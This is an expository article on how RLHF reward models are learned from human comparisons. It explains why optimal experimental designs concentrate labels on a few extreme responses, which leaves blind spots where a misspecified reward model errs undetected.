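# Optimal data collection under a misspecified reward model, and the blind spots it creates

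## How is a reward model learned from comparisons, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good people would find the response. Language model developers need one because people cannot judge every output a model produces during training. So they collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to it, and then use its scores in place of further human judgements. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

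Human judgements cost money, so it matters which ones a developer collects. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, finds the measurements that give the most precise estimates of an assumed model's parameters on a fixed budget. These designs tend to concentrate on a few extreme comparisons, and if the assumed model is wrong, its errors can lie among responses that nobody compared.

### The pipeline

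*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a language model already trained on written examples of good answers. They give it a prompt $x$, it produces two responses, and an annotator picks the better one. They repeat this for many prompts and fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the resulting comparisons. The reward model is often the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

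The last step trains a policy, which is a language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model from which preference training began. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The optimal policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, so errors in the reward are exponentiated. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by one unit makes its probability, relative to that of a correctly scored response, about 22,000 times too high. A modest error can therefore lead to reward overoptimization, where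 further training raises the learned reward while true quality falls.

### From choices to numbers

A comparison yields only a winner, and to get from winners to scores one has to assume something about how people choose. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. When the rewards are equal, each response is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility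 and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. These are strong assumptions, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and does not claim that human values are a single number.

Some developers ask for a ranking of $K$ responses instead of a choice between two. The usual extension is the Plackett-Luce model, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes as choosing the best remaining item over and over. If $\sigma(k)$ now denotes the response in place $k$ of the ranking, then

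$$P(\text{ranking} \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r(x, y_{\sigma(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r(x, y_{\sigma(j)})}.$$

For $K = 2$ this is Bradley-Terry again.

Theorists mostly assume a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, a weighted sum of known features $\phi$ with unknown weights $\theta$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed as the features. The linear form makes calculation possible, but it simplifies practice a good deal, since practitioners usually train the lower layers too.

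We then fit the weights $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. For pairs, that means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the dataset, where $y^+$ is the winner and $y^-$ the loser. With a linear reward, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences $\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$.

Comparisons identify only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If you add 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt, the predicted choices stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the KL penalty also stays the same. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the fit.

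### Why labels are scarce, and what a design is

A language model can cheaply write a hundred responses to a prompt, but they form 4,950 pairs, and a person has to read both responses in a pair to judge it. Labelling every pair would be expensive, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many of the comparisons would be uninformative.

Reward models are learned from sparse data. Sun and colleagues note that in the public arena where users compare chatbots, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, let alone for responses that do not exist yet. Using features makes the problem tractable, because each comparison then provides information about every other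 response with related features. It also makes the assumed form of the reward important, since that form alone determines how information from one comparison is applied to other responses.

A design is a probability distribution over possible queries, such as pairs of responses, that sets how often annotators see each one. If a design gives a pair probability 0.2 and the budget is 1,000 labels, annotators see that pair about 200 times. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, with lists of $K$ responses as the queries. They assume a linear reward and, for ranked lists, Plackett-Luce choices, and they compute the best design before collecting any labels.

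### When the reward has the wrong shape

A model is misspecified when no value of its parameters makes it match the truth. The simplest case here is a true reward that is not linear in the chosen features. For example, the quality of an answer often rises with length until the extra text becomes padding, and then it falls. A reward of the form "weight times length" cannot rise and then fall, whatever the weight.

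There is some indirect evidence for curves like this. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained neural reward models on a public preference dataset, then fitted a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The reward rose almost linearly with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. Several earlier correction methods had assumed a straight line. These curves describe the reward models' scores, and true quality may follow a different curve. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, found a related bend in human choices. Annotators favoured the longer of two answers more strongly as the gap in length grew, but less so once the gap passed 100 words. The paper's tentative explanation is that very long answers in those languages may have contained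 gibberish.

More comparisons do not fix a misspecified reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents a theorem showing this for linear rewards. For some sets of responses and populations of annotators, every annotator prefers one response to another, but the fitted reward ranks the two the wrong way round, even though the learner sees everyone's preferences over every pair. This can happen because a single weight vector is fitted to all the comparisons, and comparisons that point in a common direction can outweigh the unanimous pair. For example, if most pairs in the data favor the longer response, the fitted weight on length is positive, and a bloated answer scores higher than a medium one even when nobody would choose the bloated one.

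### When people do not choose as the model assumes

With enough data, fitting a separate, unconstrained score for every response would fix the length problem, but it would not correct errors in the choice model, the rule that turns rewards into choices.

Preferences can be circular. Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No assignment of scores can reproduce these majorities. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% preference for every pair, although 67% of the annotators agree on each one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if three or more labellers rank responses at random, the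 probability of such a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real annotators do not rank at random, so this result does not show how common cycles are in actual data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that one person's preferences can also be circular when a different attribute decides each comparison.

Pooling annotators with different preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when the pooled preferences contain no cycle. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry choosers may not itself be a Bradley-Terry chooser. In one of their examples, half the annotators assign rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. Pooled together, they prefer the first response to the third 57.5% of the time and the second to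 the third 52.0% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, those two figures imply that the first should beat the second 55.5% of the time, but it does so only 49.8% of the time.

Real annotators have mixed preferences, at least about length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 7% of participants asked at least once for a shorter response, and 24% asked at least once for a longer one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat such cases as examples of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. The annotator's identity is one example. Another is the instruction the annotator was following. One widely used dataset, for instance, pools comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness.

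Near-duplicate responses split the vote when annotators choose among several responses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine that 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another. Annotators see two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, and pick a favourite. The two popular messages get 30% of the votes each, and the other message gets 40%. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to those shares gives the less popular kind a reward that is higher by $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$. If annotators see only one message of each kind, the fitted model correctly gives the popular kind the higher reward.

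Xu and colleagues then produced the effect in a real reward model, though with a single prompt and with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. About 70% of the simulated choices favoured answers by GPT-4 over answers by the older GPT-3.5. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases. When trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did so in fewer than 50%, which is worse than guessing. Pairwise data avoid this particular failure, but Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of a response can also shift the rewards in a Bradley-Terry fit to pairs, because each response's score depends on the responses it was compared with.

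### Variance, bias and the one-feature setting

A reward model can also be wrong because its parameters are still uncertain. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and two responses differ by 1 in reward. Twenty annotators compare them, and 12 choose the better one, when about 15 typically would. The estimated gap is then $\ln(12/8) \approx 0.41$. This error is not misspecification, and more labels will gradually reduce it. Zhu and colleagues show that when the reward is linear in $d$ features, the error of the maximum-likelihood fit shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ comparisons, so quadrupling the labels halves it. Their measure of error weights each direction in feature space by how much the compared responses differed along it, so it ignores any direction in which they never differed.

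If we collected labels and fitted the reward model many times, with the same queries but fresh annotators, the fitted rewards would scatter around an average. The variance measures that scatter, and the bias is the distance from the average to the true reward. More labels from the same design shrink the variance towards zero, but they don't remove the bias from misspecification, because the fit converges to a reward other than the true one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify that limit as the member of the model family closest to the true preferences, on average over the pairs that people compared.

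The simplest example has one prompt and one feature. Because the prompt is fixed, we can use $x$ for the feature, a number between $-1$ and $1$ for each response. It could be length, with $-1$ for the shortest available response and $1$ for the longest. The assumed reward is linear, $\hat r(x) = \theta x$, with no constant term because a constant would cancel when two responses are compared. A query is a pair of values of $x$.

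Let the true reward be $r(x) = x - x^2$, which rises until $x = 0.5$ and then falls, and suppose annotators choose between responses exactly according to the Bradley-Terry model. If a developer compares only the shortest response with the longest, whose true rewards are $-2$ and $0$, the longest wins 88% of the time and the fitted slope converges to $\theta = 1$. The standard error of the slope is about 0.15 after 100 comparisons and about 0.015 after 10,000, by which point the line gives almost exactly the true reward difference for this pair.

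The response at $x = 0$ and the longest response have equal true rewards, so people would split evenly between them, but the fitted line gives the longest a 73% chance of being preferred. The response at $x = 0.5$, the best of all, should beat the longest 56% of the time, but the line predicts 38%. Collecting more labels on the two end points will not change either prediction.

The fitted line depends on which responses are compared. Had the developer compared only $x = 0.5$ with $x = 1$, the slope would have converged to $-0.5$. That line correctly predicts how often each of those two responses is preferred to the other, but it gives the longest response a 27% chance of being preferred to the shortest, when the true probability is 88%.

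## Why does an optimal design query so few points?

In the length example, a developer who compared only the shortest response with the longest got a reward model that misjudged the responses in between. Yet if the reward really were a straight line with that slope, no other choice of queries would estimate the slope more precisely. Optimal design theory assumes the model is correct, and a few extreme responses are then often enough to estimate every parameter.

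The theory is simplest for ratings, where an annotator gives a single response a number. Comparisons need only small changes.

### The information matrix

Suppose each rating equals a linear reward $\theta \cdot \phi$ plus random noise with variance 1, and there are $d$ features. Let $\phi_i$ be the feature vector of candidate response $i$, and let $\xi_i$ be the share of the labels that the design gives to it. The information matrix is

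$$M(\xi) = \sum_i \xi_i\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top.$$

After $n$ ratings, the least-squares estimate of $\theta$ has covariance matrix $M(\xi)^{-1}/n$, and the predicted reward of a response with features $\phi$ has variance $\phi^\top M(\xi)^{-1}\phi / n$. The further the queried responses extend along some direction in feature space, the smaller the variance in that direction. Neither formula contains the ratings or the true $\theta$, so a developer can work out how precise a design's estimates will be before collecting any ratings.

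*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the corresponding matrix for Bradley-Terry comparisons. The difference between the two responses' features replaces $\phi_i$, and each term is multiplied by $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the first response wins. This factor is largest at $p_i = 0.5$ and close to zero when the result is nearly certain. An informative comparison therefore needs two responses with very different features but an uncertain winner, and these requirements conflict. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess match between the world champion and a beginner, which provides little information about how good either player is.

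The probabilities depend on $\theta$, which is unknown. One workaround is to assume that both options in every comparison are equally likely to win. Then $p_i(1-p_i)$ is always 1/4 and, as *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) points out, the problem reduces to a linear model of the feature differences, which is what treating comparisons as linear means.

### Three ways to score a design

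One design may estimate the weight on length better and another the weight on politeness, so choosing between them requires scoring each with a single number. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) surveys the usual scores, which are named by letters.

- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$. This makes the confidence region for $\theta$, which is an ellipsoid, as small in volume as possible.
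- An A-optimal design minimises the trace of $M^{-1}$, and so the average variance of the estimated weights.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $\phi^\top M^{-1} \phi$ over all candidates, which is the variance of the least certain prediction.

A practical advantage of the D-criterion is that its optimal design stays the same when the units of a feature change, say from words to characters, whereas the A-optimal design can change. Shen and colleagues also prefer the D-criterion because it avoids inverting the matrix and doesn't require listing the responses whose predictions matter.

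The G-criterion does not safeguard against blind spots, even though it covers every candidate, including those that nobody labels. It controls only the variance under the assumed model and contains no term for bias.

### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

Precise weights and precise predictions are different goals, but they lead to the same designs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that a design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal, and that this happens exactly when

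$$\max_i\; \phi_i^\top M(\xi)^{-1} \phi_i = d.$$

The average of $\phi_i^\top M^{-1}\phi_i$ over the design's own queries is the trace of $M^{-1}M$, which is $d$, so the largest value can't be below $d$ for any design. Moving a tiny share of the labels to candidate $i$ changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate $\phi_i^\top M^{-1}\phi_i - d$. If the determinant is at its maximum, no such move can raise it, so $\phi_i^\top M^{-1}\phi_i$ is at most $d$ for every candidate, and the largest value is exactly $d$.

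With 10 features and 1,000 ratings, the least certain prediction has a standard error of $\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.1$, whether there are a thousand candidate responses or ten million.

The values average $d$ over the queried responses and none exceeds $d$, so every queried response has a value of exactly $d$. This means, oddly, that once all the labels are in, the model's predictions are least certain at the responses that annotators rated, though they may be equally uncertain at some others.

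### How many responses get labels

Some optimal design has at most $d(d+1)/2$ support points, however many candidates there are. Huan and colleagues trace this to Carathéodory's theorem. The information matrix is a weighted average of matrices that each come from a single response. It is symmetric, so it has only $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, and by the theorem, an average in a space of that dimension never needs more than $d(d+1)/2 + 1$ of these matrices. The optimal matrix lies on the boundary of the set of possible averages, which lowers the bound by one. A design also needs at least $d$ support points, since otherwise some combination of the model's weights would have no effect on any queried response.

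Nearly optimal designs can use far fewer points when $d$ is large. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses a design with at most $4d \log\log d + 16$ support points whose largest value of $\phi_i^\top M^{-1}\phi_i$ is at most $2d$, so its worst standard error is at most 41% above the optimum. With 100 features, the bound is 5,050 responses for an exactly optimal design and about 630 for the near-optimal one, using natural logarithms. Out of a million candidates, the near-optimal design would leave more than 99.9% without a label.

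Lattimore and colleagues also describe the geometry using the smallest ellipsoid that is centred at the origin and contains every candidate's feature vector. The support points of the optimal design all lie on its surface, where $\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi = d$, and candidates strictly inside it get no labels. The same design would still be optimal if a developer added another million responses to the interior. For comparisons treated as linear, the vectors are feature differences, so pairs of similar responses lie near the centre and pairs of extreme opposites lie on the surface.

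These designs assign each point a share of the budget, but a real study needs a whole number of labels at each point. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that the relative loss from rounding shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so it is small when the number of labels $n$ is large.

### One feature, with ratings

In the earlier example, a single feature $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Ratings have a fixed zero point, so the straight-line model now includes a constant and becomes $a + bx$. The feature vector is $(1, x)$, $d$ is 2, and the determinant of $M$ equals the variance of $x$ across the queries. This variance is largest when half the queries are at $-1$ and half at $1$. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (Azriel, 2021) cites the same design as the classical answer under another criterion, which averages the prediction error over the interval.

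Spreading queries evenly over the interval is more cautious than querying only the two end points, but it takes three times as many labels to estimate the slope equally well, because the variance of $x$ is 1/3 instead of 1.

The candidates here form a line segment from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$. The smallest centred ellipse containing the segment is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$, which touches it only at its two end points.

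For a quadratic, $a + bx + cx^2$, the optimal design gives a third of the labels to each of $-1$, $0$ and $1$. If the two ends split a share $w$ of the labels equally and the middle gets the rest, the determinant is $w^2(1-w)$, which peaks at $w = 2/3$. With those weights, the variance of a prediction is $(3 - 4.5x^2 + 4.5x^4)/n$. The numerator equals 3 at the three queried points and is smaller everywhere else, so by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem no other placement of the queries can do better.

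This pattern continues for higher-degree polynomials. An optimal design for a polynomial with $d$ coefficients needs only $d$ points, which is called the de la Garza phenomenon. Yang (2009), in *On the de la Garza Phenomenon*, showed that it extends to many nonlinear models. A design with as many support points as parameters is called saturated. *A note on the de la Garza phenomenon for locally optimal designs* (2011) explains that where the phenomenon holds, every design has a saturated counterpart whose information matrix is at least as good. Spreading the queries over more points then doesn't improve the precision of any parameter estimate.

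### One feature, with comparisons

In a comparison the constant cancels, so only the slope remains and $d$ is 1. If we treat comparisons as linear, the information from the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ is proportional to $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. This value is largest for the pair $(-1, 1)$, where it is 4, so the optimal design uses that pair for every query. For pairs drawn at random from the interval, the value averages 2/3, so a developer using them would need six times as many labels for the same precision.

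Under the full Bradley-Terry model, very unequal pairs lose some of their value because their outcomes are too predictable. Let $u = \theta(x_1 - x_2)$ be the reward gap. One comparison then carries information about $\theta$ equal to

$$(x_1 - x_2)^2\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) = \frac{1}{\theta^2}\; u^2\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big).$$

For a given $\theta$, the best pair maximises $u^2\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $u\,(2\sigma(u) - 1) = 2$, and the positive solution is $u \approx 2.4$. At that gap the better response wins about 92% of the time.

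| Reward gap $u$ | Win rate of the better response | $u^2\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues, in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, derived the same gap for transport surveys. Survey designers at the time mostly favoured choices between almost equally appealing options, because they thought difficult choices carry the most information, but Toner and colleagues recommended choices with probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083. When they tested their method on motorists' parking choices, it outperformed a conventional design, even though its parameter estimates were further from the values they had assumed when planning it.

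With only one feature, close calls provide little information because two responses with nearly equal rewards must also have nearly equal values of that feature. With several features, two responses can have equal rewards and still be very different, for example if one is more accurate and the other is clearer. If annotators split evenly between them, that is evidence of how they trade accuracy against clarity.

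In the one-feature setting, the largest available gap is $2\theta$ for positive $\theta$. If the slope is at most 1.2, this gap is at most 2.4, so the end points are still the best pair and again receive every query. This covers the fitted slope of 1 in the earlier example. For a steeper slope such as $\theta = 3$, the ideal pair is only 0.8 apart. The pairs $(-0.4, 0.4)$ and $(0.2, 1)$ are equally good, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. A developer could spread such pairs along the whole interval without losing precision, but the criterion gives no reason to do so.

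All of this requires a guess at $\theta$ before the data arrive. Statisticians call the result a locally optimal design, and Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016), in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, warn that such designs can quickly lose efficiency when the guess is wrong. If a developer plans for $\theta = 1$ and queries the end points, but the true slope is 3, the gap is 6 and each label carries only a fifth of the information it could have. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two remedies: average over a range of plausible values, or update the guess as labels come in. Averaging can increase the number of support points, and Huan and colleagues note that the upper bounds on that number no longer hold in general. Both remedies address uncertainty about the parameters of the assumed model, but neither is meant to test whether the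 reward is actually linear.

### Why labels in the middle add no precision

For the two-point rating design, $M$ is the identity matrix, so the variance of the predicted reward at $x$ is $(1 + x^2)/n$. That is $2/n$ at the ends and $1/n$ at $x = 0$, where there are no ratings. The prediction at $x = 0$ is the average of all $n$ ratings, half from each end. If the developer had instead collected all $n$ ratings at $x = 0$, the variance of the estimated reward there would also have been $1/n$. So if the model is right, rating the two ends provides as much information about the middle as rating the middle would, and it also lets the developer estimate the slope.

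An optimal design queries so few points because it assumes the reward follows a straight line. Under that assumption, the reward at the midpoint is the average of the rewards at the ends, so a rating at either end counts as evidence about the midpoint.

Without such an assumption, an optimal design no longer concentrates on a few points. Yang and Tan (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, consider a learner that tests options to find the one with the highest average reward. When a linear model connects the options, testing one gives information about others. When each option has its own unrelated reward, there are as many parameters as options, so the G-optimal design spreads the tests evenly over all the options. For the same reason, a reward model with a separate score for every response would need labels on every response.

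The precision is misleading when the assumption fails. Suppose the true reward is again $x - x^2$, and annotators give 10,000 ratings, half at each end. The average ratings are near $-2$ and $0$, so the fitted line is close to $-1 + x$. At $x = 0$ it predicts a reward of $-1$ with a standard error of 0.01, but the true reward there is 0, which is 100 standard errors away.

### A saturated design leaves no residuals

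An analyst would normally look for a mistake of that size in the residuals, the gaps between the observed averages and the fitted values. But two points always lie on a straight line, so the fitted line passes exactly through both averages and both residuals are zero. Individual ratings still scatter around the average at each end, but this scatter measures how much annotators disagree and is the same whether the true reward is straight or curved.

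In fact, every reward of the form

$$r(x) = x - 1 + c\,(1 - x^2)$$

equals $-2$ at one end and $0$ at the other. With $c = 0$ it is a straight line, and with $c = 1$ it is the curve from the example. With $c = 100$, the response at $x = 0$ has a true reward of 99. Ratings at the two ends have the same distribution in all three cases, so no statistical test on them can distinguish one from another, however many there are. Azriel makes the general point about the classical designs for polynomials: they don't allow the experimenter to check the model. The three-point design for a quadratic can detect a bend, but it has the same problem one degree higher, because $x^3 - x$ is zero at all three of its points.

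Comparisons of a single pair are no better, because some slope fits any win rate other than 0% or 100% perfectly.

Saturation can also hide circular preferences. Suppose a developer drops the features and gives each response its own Bradley-Terry score. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (2019) represents designs for this model as graphs, with responses as dots and queried pairs as lines between them. It proves that every saturated D-optimal design is a path. For 100 responses, the path includes every response but only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and it never returns to its starting point. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a design that compares only A with B and B with C cannot reveal the cycle, and the fitted scores will put A above C even though annotators prefer C to A.

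Optimal designs with more than $d$ support points leave some residuals. With 10 features, a design could have up to 55 support points, and the 45 beyond the minimum would give an analyst some chance to notice that a linear reward fits badly. But those residuals measure the fit only for responses on the surface of the ellipsoid. If the true reward departs from the linear model only for candidates inside the ellipsoid, the model can fit the labelled responses perfectly.

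## How are optimal designs used to collect preference data for language models?

In 2024 researchers began applying this theory to the data used to train reward models. A developer has a pool of prompts, several responses to each, and a budget for labels, and must choose which responses to show annotators. The theory applies fairly directly, but the methods differ in what annotators see in each query and in which error the developer wants to keep small.

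### Lists to rank

Mukherjee and colleagues start with a fixed set of questions, each with $K$ answers. The design assigns a share $\xi_i$ of the queries to question $i$, and in each query an annotator ranks all $K$ answers to the question.

A ranking of $K$ answers orders $K(K-1)/2$ pairs at once. Let $z_{jk} = \phi_j - \phi_k$ be the difference between the features of answers $j$ and $k$, and let the matrix $A_i$ have these differences for list $i$ as its columns. The information matrix is then

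$$M(\xi) = \sum_i \xi_i A_i A_i^\top, \qquad A_i A_i^\top = \sum_{j<k} z_{jk} z_{jk}^\top .$$

The exact information in a Plackett-Luce ranking depends on the unknown $\theta$. Mukherjee and colleagues show that this information is at least a fixed multiple of the sum above if neither $\theta$ nor any feature vector is longer than 1, so they maximise the determinant of that sum instead.

Their main theorem extends the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to these matrices. Under the D-optimal design, $\mathrm{tr}(A_i^\top M^{-1} A_i)$ is at most $d$ for every list, including the lists that nobody ranks. As in the original theorem, some optimal design has at most $d(d+1)/2$ support points, which here are lists. With 36 features, as in three of their four experiments, that is at most 666 lists.

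The full method, called Dope, samples lists with the optimal probabilities, fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood and sorts every list by predicted reward. After $n$ rankings, the sum of squared prediction errors over the pairs in the worst list is at most of order $K^6 d^2/n$. The factor $K^6$ may only reflect a loose proof, so it doesn't necessarily mean that long lists are a bad idea.

Mukherjee and colleagues also give an example in which uniform sampling does badly. Of 2,000 questions, 1,999 offer the same contrast between two answers, and only the last gives information about a second feature. Uniform sampling allocates one query in 2,000 to that question, while the optimal design allocates half. So an optimal design can also remove a blind spot if the neglected direction is one of the model's own features.

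### Trillions of possible queries

Fixed lists are limiting when each prompt has many responses. Choosing 10 of 100 responses to rank gives about 17 trillion possible queries, too many to give each one a variable in an optimisation program. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) solves this version of the problem.

They start from a bound on the error in a predicted reward difference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, for any feature difference $z$,

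$$|z^\top(\hat\theta - \theta)| \;\le\; \sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top M (\hat\theta-\theta)} .$$

The second factor is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms, whichever queries the developer chooses. That leaves the first factor, and the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem turns the task of minimising its largest value into the task of maximising

$$\log\det M(\xi), \qquad M(\xi) = \sum_S \xi_S \sum_{j<k \,\in\, S} z_{jk} z_{jk}^\top ,$$

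where $S$ runs over all subsets of $K$ responses. The logarithm makes the objective concave, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum. Its derivative with respect to the share of subset $S$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log\det M}{\partial \xi_S} = \mathrm{tr}\big(M^{-1}A_S A_S^\top\big) = \sum_{j<k\,\in\, S} z_{jk}^\top M^{-1} z_{jk}.$$

Each term is proportional to the variance of one predicted reward difference, so the best subset to add is the one whose pairs have the largest total variance under the current design.

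The algorithm, DopeWolfe, is a randomised version of the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard way to maximise a concave function over probability distributions.

1. Start with a design on a few subsets, and add a small multiple of the identity to $M$ so that it has an inverse.
2. Compute $z_{jk}^\top M^{-1} z_{jk}$ for every pair of responses and store the results. For 100 responses, that is only 4,950 numbers.
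3. Draw $R$ subsets at random, score each by adding up the stored numbers for its pairs, and keep the subset $S$ with the highest score.
4. Find the step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that maximises $\log\det\big((1-\alpha)M + \alpha A_S A_S^\top\big)$.
5. Multiply all existing shares by $1-\alpha$, add $\alpha$ to the share of $S$, update $M^{-1}$, and return to step 2.

The ordinary Frank-Wolfe method would score all 17 trillion subsets in step 3. The random draw avoids this. One subset changes $M$ only by a low-rank matrix, so steps 4 and 5 don't need to invert the full matrix again.

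Step 5 keeps the support small by rescaling the existing shares and giving a positive share to at most one new subset. After 1,000 rounds, the design uses at most 1,000 more subsets than it started with. An ordinary gradient step could change every share at once.

Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but their bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of subsets divided by $R$. For 17 trillion subsets and $R = 100{,}000$, that ratio is about 170 million. The bound is pessimistic because they assume that a round makes no progress unless the random draw includes the best of all the subsets. In their experiments, around 100 rounds were typically enough.

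The optimal design can leave out most responses because the determinant favours subsets with large feature differences. Ten of the 17 trillion subsets would be enough to show all 100 responses. In the one-feature example, suppose the 100 responses are spaced evenly by length from $-1$ to $1$. The sum of squared differences among ten responses is largest for the five shortest and the five longest, so the optimal design has annotators rank those same ten every time and never shows them the other 90. Longer lists do add comparisons among the five longest responses, but these cover only lengths from about 0.92 to 1.

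### Designing for the response that gets chosen

A developer needs precise weights only to pick responses, so in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), Scheid, Boursier and colleagues measure a design by its simple regret. The developer fits a reward to the collected labels and uses it to pick a response to each prompt. The simple regret is the gap in true reward between the best available response and the one picked, on the prompt in the pool where that gap is largest.

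Scheid and colleagues' method treats every within-prompt feature difference as a candidate, computes a nearly D-optimal design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, and gives each pair its share of the $T$ labels, rounded up. The regret can't exceed the error in one predicted reward difference, so the Cauchy-Schwarz bound applies again. Its two factors are of order $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d/T}$, so the regret is at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that if $d \ge 16$ and $T \ge d^2$, every method has regret of at least $d e^{-5}/(4\sqrt{T})$ on some problem.

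The two bounds grow with $d$ and $T$ in the same way, but their constants are far apart. Rewards here lie between $-1$ and $1$, so regret can't exceed 2, yet with 100 features the upper bound on expected regret stays above 2 until the developer has more than 30 million labels. The upper bound is therefore useful for deciding how budgets should scale, but of little help in estimating how many labels a project needs.

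The guarantee also depends on seeing the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must choose a pair of responses to each, some sequences of prompts keep the regret above a fixed constant for any method, even when the reward is exactly linear.

### Designing for the final policy

A reward model is usually used to train a policy, and some of its errors hardly affect that policy. The design in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) takes this into account. The paper studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy is optimal for some implicit reward, and rearranging the formula for the optimal policy shows that this reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt.

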